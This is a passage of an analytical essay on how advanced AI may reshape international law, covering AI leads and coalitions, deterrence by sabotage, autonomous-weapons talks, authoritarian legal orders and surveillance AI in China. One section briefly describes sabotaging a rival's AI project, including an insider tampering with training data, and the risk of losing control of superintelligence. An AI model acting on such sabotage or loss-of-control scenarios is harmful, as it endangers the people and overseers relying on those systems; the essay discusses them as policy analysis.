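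The result depends on the assumption that growth accelerates. With ordinary exponential growth (*n* = 1), the ratio would never change. The model also leaves out imitation, although a country that is behind can often copy what the leader has worked out. If a lead did grow in this way, MacAskill and Moorhouse think one country or coalition could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, which would make it a world government in practice. They also expect an early leader to use its influence to shape international regulation in its own favour. The resulting rules would bind other countries more than the leader.

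Anthropic argues that democracies need a lead in AI to achieve favourable terms with authoritarian states. Governments have always tried to negotiate from strength, and a treaty that favours one side is still law. But the weaker side has a strong reason to abandon such a treaty once the balance of power shifts.

History only partly supports this theory. In 1945 the United States had by far the world's largest economy and the only nuclear weapons. It could have done without common rules more easily than any other state, yet it helped found the United Nations and accepted a ban on aggressive war. But it also kept a veto over enforcement. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control, on the condition that it keep its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused.

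A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* observed that atomic bombs have been used in war only while one country had a monopoly on them. That is a single case, from the end of a total war. The American monopoly lasted another four years, through the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and the United States did not use the bomb again. American leaders then wanted allies against the Soviet Union and markets for American goods. A country leading in AI might obey the law for similar reasons, unless AI removed its need for allies and markets.

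### Rivals who would sabotage a leader

A lead can also weaken the law through how other states react to it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). They were responding in part to a US congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project to build such a system.

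"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that China would feel threatened by a US project to build superintelligence whether the project succeeded or failed. If the United States controlled the superintelligence, it could dictate terms to China, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. China would therefore try to stop the project before it finished, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

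They describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. A state would begin with espionage and then turn to covert sabotage, for instance by having an insider tamper with training data. It could then launch open cyberattacks against a data centre's cooling or power supply and, in the extreme case, fire missiles at the building. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

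Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation could be stable and would not require lengthy treaty negotiations, but it is less reassuring for international law. The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and many governments accept that it may also act when an attack is imminent. To justify bombing a data centre in peacetime, a government would have to treat a research project as an attack. Other governments could then use the same reasoning to justify attacking a laboratory or power station that frightened them.

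The idea has precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so. They also expect fear to make governments careless about their own projects. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They warn that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control above ten per cent if the alternative were falling behind.

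Even this standoff would need some agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002, citing missile threats from other states. Russia was by then far weaker than the Soviet Union had been, which fits the theory that a state values a mutual limit less once its rival declines.

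Hendrycks and colleagues attack a secret bid for monopoly, which differs from Amodei's coalition, and they too want the United States to stay competitive and make more of its own chips. But if a three-year lead really would make the other side's forces obsolete, and if leads grow, a rival has good reason to act well before the gap is that wide. Seeking a lead openly therefore becomes more dangerous as the lead becomes more valuable. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

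Supporters of a lead can reply that sabotage may not deter anyone. A government would have to know how far a rival's project had got and which of many data centres mattered, and be confident that its attack would not start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues say that setting thresholds for action and watching rival projects are among the problems with no clean technical solution. A threat that depends on such uncertain information could fail to prevent a lead and still cause a conflict.

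### Alliances between states and companies

Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government that wants to lead needs their help. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* explains how this draws states away from common institutions. He calls the leading companies "digital warlords" because they control things that governments need and cannot easily replace. Nvidia supplies 92 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC accounts for 65 per cent of the world's contract chip output. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has become the standard for AI development without any government's agreement.

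International trade law does little to restrain companies, because governments designed it to restrain one another. It also does little to limit how governments respond, since many of their measures, such as export controls on chips, fall outside World Trade Organization (WTO) rules or within their national security exceptions. Governments can't do enough alone because chips, talent, energy and capital are scattered around the world. They therefore strike deals with companies and with one another, forming what Weymouth calls a techno-bloc.

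He calls these arrangements illiberal because they are opaque, transactional and exclusive. The term refers to how the arrangements work, not how their members govern themselves, so a bloc made up entirely of liberal democracies could be illiberal in this sense. Large multinational companies used to lobby for open trade, but the leading AI companies now often side with governments that want to restrict it, in return for cheap energy, investment or market access.

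Simon Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, sees a more basic shift of power from governments to companies, and thinks the divide between public and private power may matter more than the one between East and West. He is a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore and was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI. Companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked for 2022. In 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory alone, as much as the US government spent on academic AI research outside defence.

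Chesterman thinks the United Nations is poorly equipped for this because it is an organisation of states and often resists giving companies a direct role. In its first resolution on regulating AI, adopted in March 2024, the General Assembly merely encouraged the private sector to obey applicable laws. He compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which once controlled half of global trade and had its own army, though he grants that they lack that kind of economic and military power. He also notes the counterargument that some authoritarian governments use such companies to strengthen themselves.

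Chesterman stresses that governments are reluctant to regulate, while Weymouth stresses their efforts to regain control. Both can be true of the same government. It may decline to restrain a company at home because it needs that company against a rival abroad, and then give the company a part in making policy.

This is a serious problem for Amodei's coalition, which he says would require close cooperation between companies and democratic governments. The coalition also closely resembles a techno-bloc, because it would share chips among members and deny them to others. Published standards and open admission would set it apart, but a coalition short of money or electricity would face pressure to relax those standards. Weymouth describes a 2025 agreement in which the United Arab Emirates gained access to leading Nvidia chips. In return, it accepted American security standards for the technology,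 offered to finance infrastructure and promised cheap energy. The United Arab Emirates is a closed autocracy, and the agreement did not require it to become more democratic.

### Objections from China and poorer countries

The Chinese government objects to such blocs on grounds of equality. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It opposed exclusive groups that draw ideological lines and obstruct other countries' progress in AI, and criticised technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. It also opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Amodei hoped in 2024 that democracies would supply information and AI services that autocracies could not block, which the Chinese government would presumably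 consider interference.

This appeals to a real principle, since international law does not give a democracy more rights than an autocracy. It also suits China, which would gain from freer access to American chips. China forms blocs of its own, too. Weymouth describes its restrictions on exports of strategic raw materials and its Digital Silk Road, a programme that combines cloud services and fibre-optic cables with surveillance systems. He cites a study that found 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. An equal right to develop AI also does not include a right to buy another country's chips, because a state may generally choose its trading partners unless a treaty limits that choice.

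Governments of poorer countries tend to worry less about who leads in AI than about being left out. Chesterman reports that the UN's advisory body examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that the seven wealthy members of the G7 belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. He adds that many people in developing countries fear "missed uses" of AI more than its misuse. Leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 and asked for global governance of AI that meets the needs of all countries, with the United Nations at its core.

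In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. He defended his country's nuclear tests in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid", which objected to a system that let five powers keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else. An AI coalition that offered medicine and economic growth to countries that stopped competing could face the same charge.

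Amodei takes the material part of this seriously. In 2024 he wrote that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI made rich countries richer while doing little for poor ones, and he guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest within five to ten years of powerful AI. Many governments would welcome that, but the BRICS leaders asked to help write the rules as well as to receive the benefits. A coalition that began with democracies would represent about a quarter of the world's people.

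### Can a coalition that excludes rivals uphold universal law?

Exclusive groups of states have denied technology to rivals before while still making international law with them. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. During those years, the two sides agreed to two treaties open to all states, the Outer Space Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to several limits on their own arsenals.

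An exclusive group can also grow into a nearly universal one. Twenty-three countries negotiated the 1947 trade agreement that became the basis of the WTO, which now has more than 160 members, including China, which joined in 2001. Amodei hopes his coalition will follow roughly this path, with more countries joining as they find the rules worth accepting.

Neither example fits Amodei's plan very well. The Cold War rivals signed most of their treaties when each could destroy the other and needed the other's restraint, whereas he wants the coalition to have military superiority. The trade agreement did not require its members to be democracies and was not meant to hold any country back. These precedents suggest that a coalition could uphold universal law if it left its rivals something to bargain with and let them join without changing their form of government.

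Amodei's June proposal partly meets the second condition, since it promises that members will keep authority over their own affairs. But in his January essay, he raises what he calls a stronger version of his position, that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. A coalition that acted on that belief would find it hard to treat autocracies as legal equals, and autocracies would have little reason to trust its promises about sovereignty.

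Past attempts to put new weapons under common control also give outsiders reason to be suspicious. Chesterman draws on the historian Waqar Zaidi, who studied proposals from the first half of the twentieth century for an international air force. Many of the early plans relied on the armed services of particular countries, often the proposer's own, flying an international flag. The drafters of the UN Charter eventually settled for a promise that states would make forces available to the Security Council under special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one.

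### Would restraint hand the lead to autocracies?

Amodei replies to all these objections that the alternatives are worse. He argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple and that the technology is enormously valuable. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would carry on, and no one could force them to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, arguing that armed forces want exactly the dangerous capabilities that a pause would forbid, and that without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

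This is a strong argument against a one-sided halt to development, but a much weaker one against legal restraint in general. A democracy does not fall behind in AI because it respects its neighbours' borders or declines to sabotage a rival's data centre. Amodei, in setting his own red lines, assumes that a country can give up some uses of AI and still lead. How far restraint sets a state back depends on what it gives up, and following many of the oldest rules of international law would set a leader in AI back very little.

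Amodei also proposes a way to slow AI development without stopping it. If democracies deny chips to autocracies, they gain a few years to build AI more carefully while remaining ahead. They might not use the time that way, because companies inside the leading country would still be competing with each other. Amodei relies on industry standards and regulation to contain this competition, but he admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even his modest proposals because so much money is at stake.

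MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a selection effect that supports part of his case. If cutting corners on safety or ethics speeds up growth, the least scrupulous countries will gain on the others, and the more careful ones may lower their standards to keep up. A comfortable lead would relieve that pressure on the leader but increase it on the countries behind, which might respond by taking greater risks with safety or by attacking the leader's data centres.

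There is still some room for agreement. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except on biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." Hendrycks and colleagues also think that all states have an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A rule of that kind could survive even if one country were far ahead of its rivals, because a lead in AI does not protect a country from an epidemic.

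## The case that international law will change rather than collapse

Some international lawyers expect international law to outlast the rise of AI, partly because no government can manage epidemics and many other problems alone. Governments may adapt the rules to AI, as they adapted them to satellites. Illiberal states need rules too, so they might rewrite the law in their own favour rather than abandon it. AI could also strengthen compliance by making violations easier to detect.

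These arguments concern different parts of international law. Rules on borders, embassies, treaties and shipping are older than most democracies, while liberal international law mostly dates from after 1945. Liberal international law includes human rights treaties, international criminal courts, election monitoring and tribunals that can rule against governments. It could lose its force while the older rules remained in effect.

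### What governments have agreed about AI

States often begin by applying old rules to new technology. In 2013 a group of UN experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do on computer networks. In 2017 a later group failed to agree on how it applies, for instance on when a cyberattack justifies self-defence. Burchardt warns that persistent gaps and ambiguities may undermine the law's ability to guide conduct. She also notes that companies fill some of the gaps. Meta, for example, writes the rules for speech on its platforms and created a board to judge disputes about them.

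The main new treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. The convention requires them to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a remedy when AI violates their rights. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

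The negotiators won these signatures by allowing exceptions. The convention is binding liberal law on AI, but it does not cover national defence, which includes the military uses that worry Danzig and Maas most. Members may also exempt whatever they do to protect national security. They must address the risks from private companies, but may choose between applying the convention's obligations to them and taking other measures. Neither China nor Russia took part in the negotiations.

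The leading states have become less willing to endorse international statements on military AI. At a summit in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. About 60 endorsed a somewhat more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on matters such as human responsibility and testing, and neither the United States nor China was among them. None of the three texts was legally binding.

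### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest negotiations concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 1995, before any army relied on lasers designed to blind people, its members banned them. Autonomous weapons are much more useful to armies, and members still have not agreed on a protocol after more than ten years of discussion.

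Most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed a resolution calling for further talks on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. When an Assembly committee voted on a similar resolution in November 2025, 156 states supported it and five opposed it, now including the United States.

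The CCW, however, works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments as supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), that count includes states that were only open to negotiating. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers such weapons.

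The week began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was then weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night, the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

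Under the final decision, a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, but whether the instrument will be binding is left open. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

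Russia's position is a version of the claim that law adapts. On this view, states don't need a new treaty because the old duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians already governs autonomous weapons. Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. For example, a weapon counted only if nobody could stop it once launched.

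### Are declarations a step towards binding law?

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, thinks that the growing number of agreements on AI may do harm. He supports non-binding rules when they prepare the way for binding ones, as decades of guidelines on data protection did for the EU's privacy law. He calls these rules iterative, and calls rules that take the place of enforcement substitutive. He argues that substitutive rules give people a false sense of protection, which reduces the pressure for real regulation, and that each new declaration carries less weight than the last. He considers most international agreements on AI substitutive, including the declaration that 28 governments signed at Bletchley in England in 2023 and the one that 88 countries and international organisations adopted in New Delhi in 2026.

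Floridi suggests four signs that a text is meant to lead to further action: it has a review mechanism or an expiry date, sets a timetable towards a binding instrument, gives specific duties to identifiable actors, and requires some monitoring or reporting. By these criteria the CCW decision is better than a summit declaration, because it gives a named group a task and two years to finish it. But it does not require a binding result, and any member can still block one.

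Those who expect international law to adapt can reply that binding regimes take time. The first atomic bombs fell in 1945, but the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968. Floridi accepts this precedent but sees two differences. AI changes within months or years, while nuclear technology changed over decades, and the states and companies best placed to bring order to AI have the least interest in doing so. The second difference may be smaller than he thinks. The United States and the Soviet Union had little wish to limit themselves in 1968 either. They backed the treaty largely because it kept the bomb from other countries while letting them keep theirs. The leaders in AI might accept a similar bargain, which would be law but would treat states unequally.

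The 98 governments could also negotiate elsewhere. When the CCW produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write their own treaty, and more than 160 eventually joined a complete ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined, although the United States used almost no such mines after 1991. Several of Russia's neighbours have since withdrawn from it. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably begin the same way, with many members but without the states whose weapons matter most. International law has adapted to AI, but so far the new binding rules do not cover the military uses on which the leading states compete.

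### What autocrats want from international law

If AI does strengthen illiberal states, those states will have more say over the rules. In *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), Ginsburg, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers how they would use that influence. He assumes that all leaders want to stay in office but face different dangers. Democratic leaders expect to lose an election eventually, and they value treaties and courts that will bind their successors. An autocrat who loses power may also lose his freedom or his life. He therefore prefers flexible agreements, avoids courts that might publicly embarrass him, and worries more about opponents at home than about foreign armies.

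Ginsburg's data on treaties and lawsuits mostly fit this theory. He classifies countries with a standard democracy score. If each country is counted once for every year it has existed since 1946, democracies make up about 40 per cent of the total. Of the 9,012 two-country treaties he examined from 1949 to 2017, 64 per cent were between two democracies, 34 per cent between a democracy and an autocracy, and only 2 per cent between two autocracies. In any given year, a pair of democracies was about 25 times as likely to conclude a treaty as a pair of autocracies.

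Part of that gap comes from how the UN collects treaties. The figures include only treaties that governments deposited with the UN, and China deposited none until 1985, fourteen years after it took its seat. Autocracies may make more agreements than the figures include. The gap is smaller for trade, investment and labour treaties.

Lawsuits are easier to count. Democracies filed 82 of the 131 contentious cases at the International Court of Justice between 1947 and 2017, or 63 per cent. The pattern does not hold in every decade, however. In the 1990s, when confidence in liberal law was at its height, democracies filed only 30 per cent of the cases although they made up 46 per cent of countries. The difference is wider in investment disputes, in which companies sue foreign governments. Investors from democracies brought 626 of the 801 claims reported up to 2015, and investors from autocracies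 brought 50. (The home country's or the other government's type was unknown for the rest.)

Ginsburg also compared the founding charters of international organisations. Charters of organisations with mostly democratic members averaged about 16,000 words, more than twice the length of the others, which suggests more precise obligations. About 30 per cent of the democratic organisations set up a court, against 19 per cent of those whose members were deeply authoritarian. But organisations of autocracies were more likely to have some kind of procedure for settling disputes, and their charters mentioned human rights at least as often. Autocrats are willing to copy the language and institutions of democracies, even if they use them differently.

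None of these figures measures how well states obey the law. They also provide little evidence about the most powerful states, because Ginsburg's theory compares types of government while holding power constant. He acknowledges that the United States is not a typical democracy and that powerful states of every kind dislike constraint. This makes the United States' agreement with Russia in Geneva less surprising.

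If autocrats avoid long commitments because they fear being overthrown, as the theory suggests, then AI that made them secure might also make them more willing to accept such commitments. Ginsburg similarly suggests that monarchs may look further ahead because they expect their children to succeed them. But a secure ruler might equally see no need to make any commitments.

### Rules that help rulers repress opponents

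Ginsburg distinguishes ordinary international law, which serves any type of government, from rules designed to help authoritarian rule survive and spread. His main example of such rules comes from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group founded in 2001 by China, Russia and four Central Asian states. Its members promise to cooperate against the "three evils" of terrorism, separatism and extremism. Separatism and extremism are vaguely defined, and later treaties extend their definitions from acts to ideology.

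The organisation's treaties exploit a change in extradition law. Traditionally, a state could refuse to hand over someone wanted by another state for a political offence. In the late twentieth century, to stop terrorists from claiming this protection, many governments removed it for crimes for which a multilateral treaty obliged both states to prosecute or extradite suspects. The organisation's members can deny it to dissidents too by adding separatism and extremism to such treaties. After a July 2009 riot in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, Kyrgyzstan detained the organisers of a protest against China, while Kazakhstan and Russia sent suspects and dissidents back.

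Mallat, in *Limits of Authoritarian International Law*, objects that liberal law shares these "evils" so closely that something else must distinguish it from authoritarian law. He has a point, since democracies wrote much of the law on terrorism that the Shanghai group extended. Ginsburg concedes that democracies have outsourced the repression of terrorists and imposed financial sanctions without due process, but replies that voters can remove a democratic government that does this.

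In *Legal Games*, Hurd (2020) instead concludes from the same evidence that both kinds of government use law as a tool to advance their goals. This weakens the contrast between them but supports the claim that law will survive, because governments have little reason to abandon a tool that works.

The UN's new cybercrime treaty is a test of what illiberal governments can achieve worldwide. Russia proposed it as an alternative to the Council of Europe's 2001 convention. In November 2019 a UN resolution to begin work on it passed by 88 votes to 58, with 34 abstentions, despite opposition from the United States and other Western countries. The project went ahead even after the invasion of Ukraine damaged Russia's reputation, and the treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in 2025.

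The UN cybercrime treaty obliges governments to share electronic evidence about serious crimes of all kinds, not just hacking. A crime counts as serious if the maximum sentence is at least four years in prison, so a government that punishes criticism harshly enough could ask other countries for its critics' messages. The treaty also contains human rights safeguards, but they are weaker than Western governments wanted, and it is too early to know how courts and police will apply them. Russia got a treaty by negotiating through the United Nations, though not exactly the one it wanted.

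### What would survive and what would not

Marko Milanovic, a professor at the University of Reading who has lived under several Serbian and Yugoslav dictatorships, describes three possible futures in *Dystopian International Law* (2026). The present order could collapse completely, perhaps into a world war, or the liberal order could recover. Between these extremes, the present order could partly collapse as authoritarian states become dominant, and international law would become the law of an authoritarian world. He thinks partial collapse is the most likely and recovery the least, though he admits that he has no hard evidence to calculate the odds.

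Milanovic expects autocrats to leave most human rights treaties in force but weaken the institutions behind them. They can take away a court's jurisdiction, appoint obedient experts or let an investigator's mandate expire. He says that China got the UN human rights office to delay its report on Xinjiang, which the High Commissioner published only on her last day in office. Autocracies are not the only states that act this way, as the United States has sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court.

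Ginsburg reached a similar view of human rights. In *Democracies and International Law* (2021), which expands his article into a book, he expects them to face severe challenges, but thinks that citizens of democracies may still benefit from cooperation in other areas. Taken together, the two scholars' expectations look roughly like this:

| Area of law | Likely effect of greater authoritarian influence |
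|---|---|
| Civil aviation and other technical rules | Continue much as before |
| Trade and investment | Cooperation continues, partly under new agreements |
| Settling disputes | More negotiation, and courts only where both sides consent to a particular case |
| Cooperation between police forces | Grows, including against dissidents |
| Human rights and international criminal law | Treaties remain, but courts and monitors lose power or independence |
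| Non-interference | Greater emphasis in official statements, uneven respect in practice |
| Bans on force and conquest | Uncertain |

Milanovic argues that autocracies will not necessarily abandon the ban on force. He writes that China has not fought a war since Korea and has a much better record on the use of force than many Western democracies. The claim about wars since Korea is wrong, because China fought India in 1962 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. The comparison with Western democracies is easier to defend for the decades since 1979, although Milanovic also notes China's aggressive conduct towards Taiwan and in the South China Sea.

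He argues from history that autocracies needed some legal order in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they were the majority, and will need one again. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because international law at that time permitted conquest. States exchanged ambassadors and signed treaties while they divided up Poland and much of Africa. Law of that kind could survive the loss of the rule that Hathaway regards as the bedrock of the present order.

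The ban on the use of force may hold up better this time. *Imperial Overstretch of International Law*, a reply to Ginsburg, observes that human rights law is arguably the most liberal part of international law, while the law on the use of force relies on very undemocratic bodies, above all the Security Council. A ban that never depended on liberal institutions could outlast them. Small autocracies have good reason to want its protection, but whether the strongest ones do depends on what they think they could gain by force.

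Milanovic adds that empty treaties may still be worth keeping, because a later government that wanted to restore human rights could revive existing texts and institutions instead of negotiating new ones. The danger is that governments will stop even pretending to follow the law. A government that offers a bad legal excuse still accepts that it needs one, and other states can challenge the excuse.

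### Checking compliance by machine

AI might also help states keep their existing commitments, a possibility Maas considers alongside the threat to treaties. Cheaper and better monitoring could make some new agreements possible too by easing each side's fear that the other is cheating.

Fishing off North Korea shows how this works. In 2017 the Security Council banned North Korea from exporting seafood and then from selling fishing rights in its waters. Most of the foreign boats there did not broadcast their positions publicly, so ordinary tracking missed them. Jaeyoon Park, of the non-profit Global Fishing Watch, and colleagues combined several kinds of satellite data to find them. Radar detected large metal vessels through cloud, and a night-time sensor picked up the bright lamps crews use to attract squid. The researchers also trained a neural network to search daylight images for pairs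 of trawlers pulling a single net. They then used the tracks of the few boats that did broadcast to work out where the fleet came from.

"Illuminating Dark Fishing Fleets in North Korea", published in 2020, used satellite images to estimate that more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fished in North Korean waters in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. It put their catch at over 160,000 tonnes of squid, worth more than $440 million. Inspectors could not have searched such a large area by ship, and North Korea would not have let them in. But the images did not show whether the Chinese government had approved the fishing or the crews were acting illegally on their own. China said that it enforced the UN sanctions.

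Detecting a violation also does not punish the state responsible. A UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence, which may damage a state's reputation or give others grounds to retaliate. But it does not speak for the United Nations, and the governments it accuses can dismiss it as a tool of their rivals.

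Who controls the tool therefore matters as much as its accuracy. Global Fishing Watch is independent of governments and publishes much of its data, but some of the images it used came from an American company and others from government satellites. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through a US government programme. A state that owned the best satellites and software could expose its rivals' violations and keep quiet about its own or its allies'. AI would then improve monitoring but make the law less equal.

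Shared control would reduce this danger. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests runs a worldwide network of sensors and gives the data to all its member states, so each can check the conclusions for itself. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, even though the treaty banning such tests has never entered into force. A similar body for satellite images would need its own access to data, published methods, and people able to review what the software flagged. The leading states would have to pay for it and accept that it would monitor them too.

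Computers have also helped with negotiation. In the late 1970s, delegates writing the law of the sea could not agree on what companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. They used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to see how different fees would affect a mine's profits, and trusted it partly because no government had built it. The model helped them agree on financial terms, but the United States then refused to sign the 1982 convention, largely because of its rules on seabed mining. AI could find more compromises like this, and much faster, but a strong state can still decide it is better off without an agreement.

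Machine monitoring is most useful for treaties about things sensors can detect, such as ships, missile silos, forests and nuclear explosions. It would help much less with a treaty on autonomous weapons, because a human-controlled drone can look exactly like one that picks its own targets. An army could switch from one to the other with a software update. Inspectors would need access to the software or to records of how soldiers used it, which few armed forces would willingly give to a rival.

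## Does AI make authoritarian rule more secure?

Predictions that autocrats will rewrite international law can come true only if those autocrats stay in power long enough. AI could help them stay in power by identifying protesters, censoring criticism and spreading propaganda. It could also mislead them, because people who fear their government hide what they think, and AI learns from what people write and do. Most of the research is about China, and the most careful studies are about facial recognition, which Chinese police were buying in large quantities before today's language models existed.

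### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether the government's purchases help Chinese AI companies. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 between facial-recognition companies and police forces or other public security agencies. A 2018 contract from Heilongjiang Province required a system covering at least 30 million people. They used official registrations to track the new software released by each of 7,837 companies.

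Public security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests the agencies were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, the agencies hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of those hired worked at desks.

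Something else, such as local growth, could explain this pattern. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for its police. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest predicted from the weather, which can affect whether people gather but gives a police department no obvious reason to buy software. They used a statistical procedure to search 18 weather measurements, including rainfall, thunder and visibility, for combinations that predicted where unrest would occur on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Purchases also rose after the unrest predicted this way, so local growth is unlikely to explain the link.

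It was harder to find out whether the AI worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with more AI might have more unrest even if the AI is effective. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest led to less of it in places that had already bought more AI. In simplified form, their equation is:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + other factors

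"Weather" is the amount of unrest that weather conditions predict, and "AI" is the amount of AI that local public security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. The other factors include lasting differences between places and changes that affected the whole country. In the basic version, *b* was about 0.92 and *c* about −0.23, so a one-standard-deviation increase in AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI and cameras together reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't explained by some local governments being richer or better run.

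The study leaves some doubt because the police chose where to buy AI and may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. The estimate of *c* is also fairly imprecise, and censorship may keep some protests out of news reports. *a* was close to zero, which means that AI made almost no difference to unrest in average weather. It weakened the surges that favourable weather would otherwise have produced, which helps a government but falls well short of ending protest.

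The companies benefited too. Within two years of its first public security contract from an area with above-average unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of this software was for shops and other commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Government contracts bring in money and can give a company access to police data, such as street-camera video, for training its AI. Unrest could therefore lead governments to buy AI, and those purchases could help companies develop better AI that gives governments firmer control.

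Beraja and colleagues warn against overstating the importance of this cycle. They conclude only that AI provides part of the Chinese government's power to coerce. They do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI, or that its progress in AI comes mainly from repression. The Communist Party had ruled for more than sixty years before the period they studied, relying on local officials, neighbourhood committees and ordinary police.

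### Who buys surveillance systems?

The same four economists then studied exports in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. The 2025 version covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the seller in 250 and the United States in 215. American companies sold mainly to established democracies, while China's deals were split almost equally between established democracies and other countries. China's surveillance AI went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, but American surveillance AI did not.

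Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest. They had not bought more in the years before, so they do not seem to have been preparing for unrest. In years of unrest they also bought more Chinese weapons, but not more of other advanced Chinese technologies. Established democracies did not react to unrest by buying Chinese surveillance AI, and American sales did not rise when buyers had more unrest.

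Elections then became less fair in many of the buying countries. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell more between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. Only one of 21 heavy buyers became an established democracy, compared with five of 23 countries that bought less.

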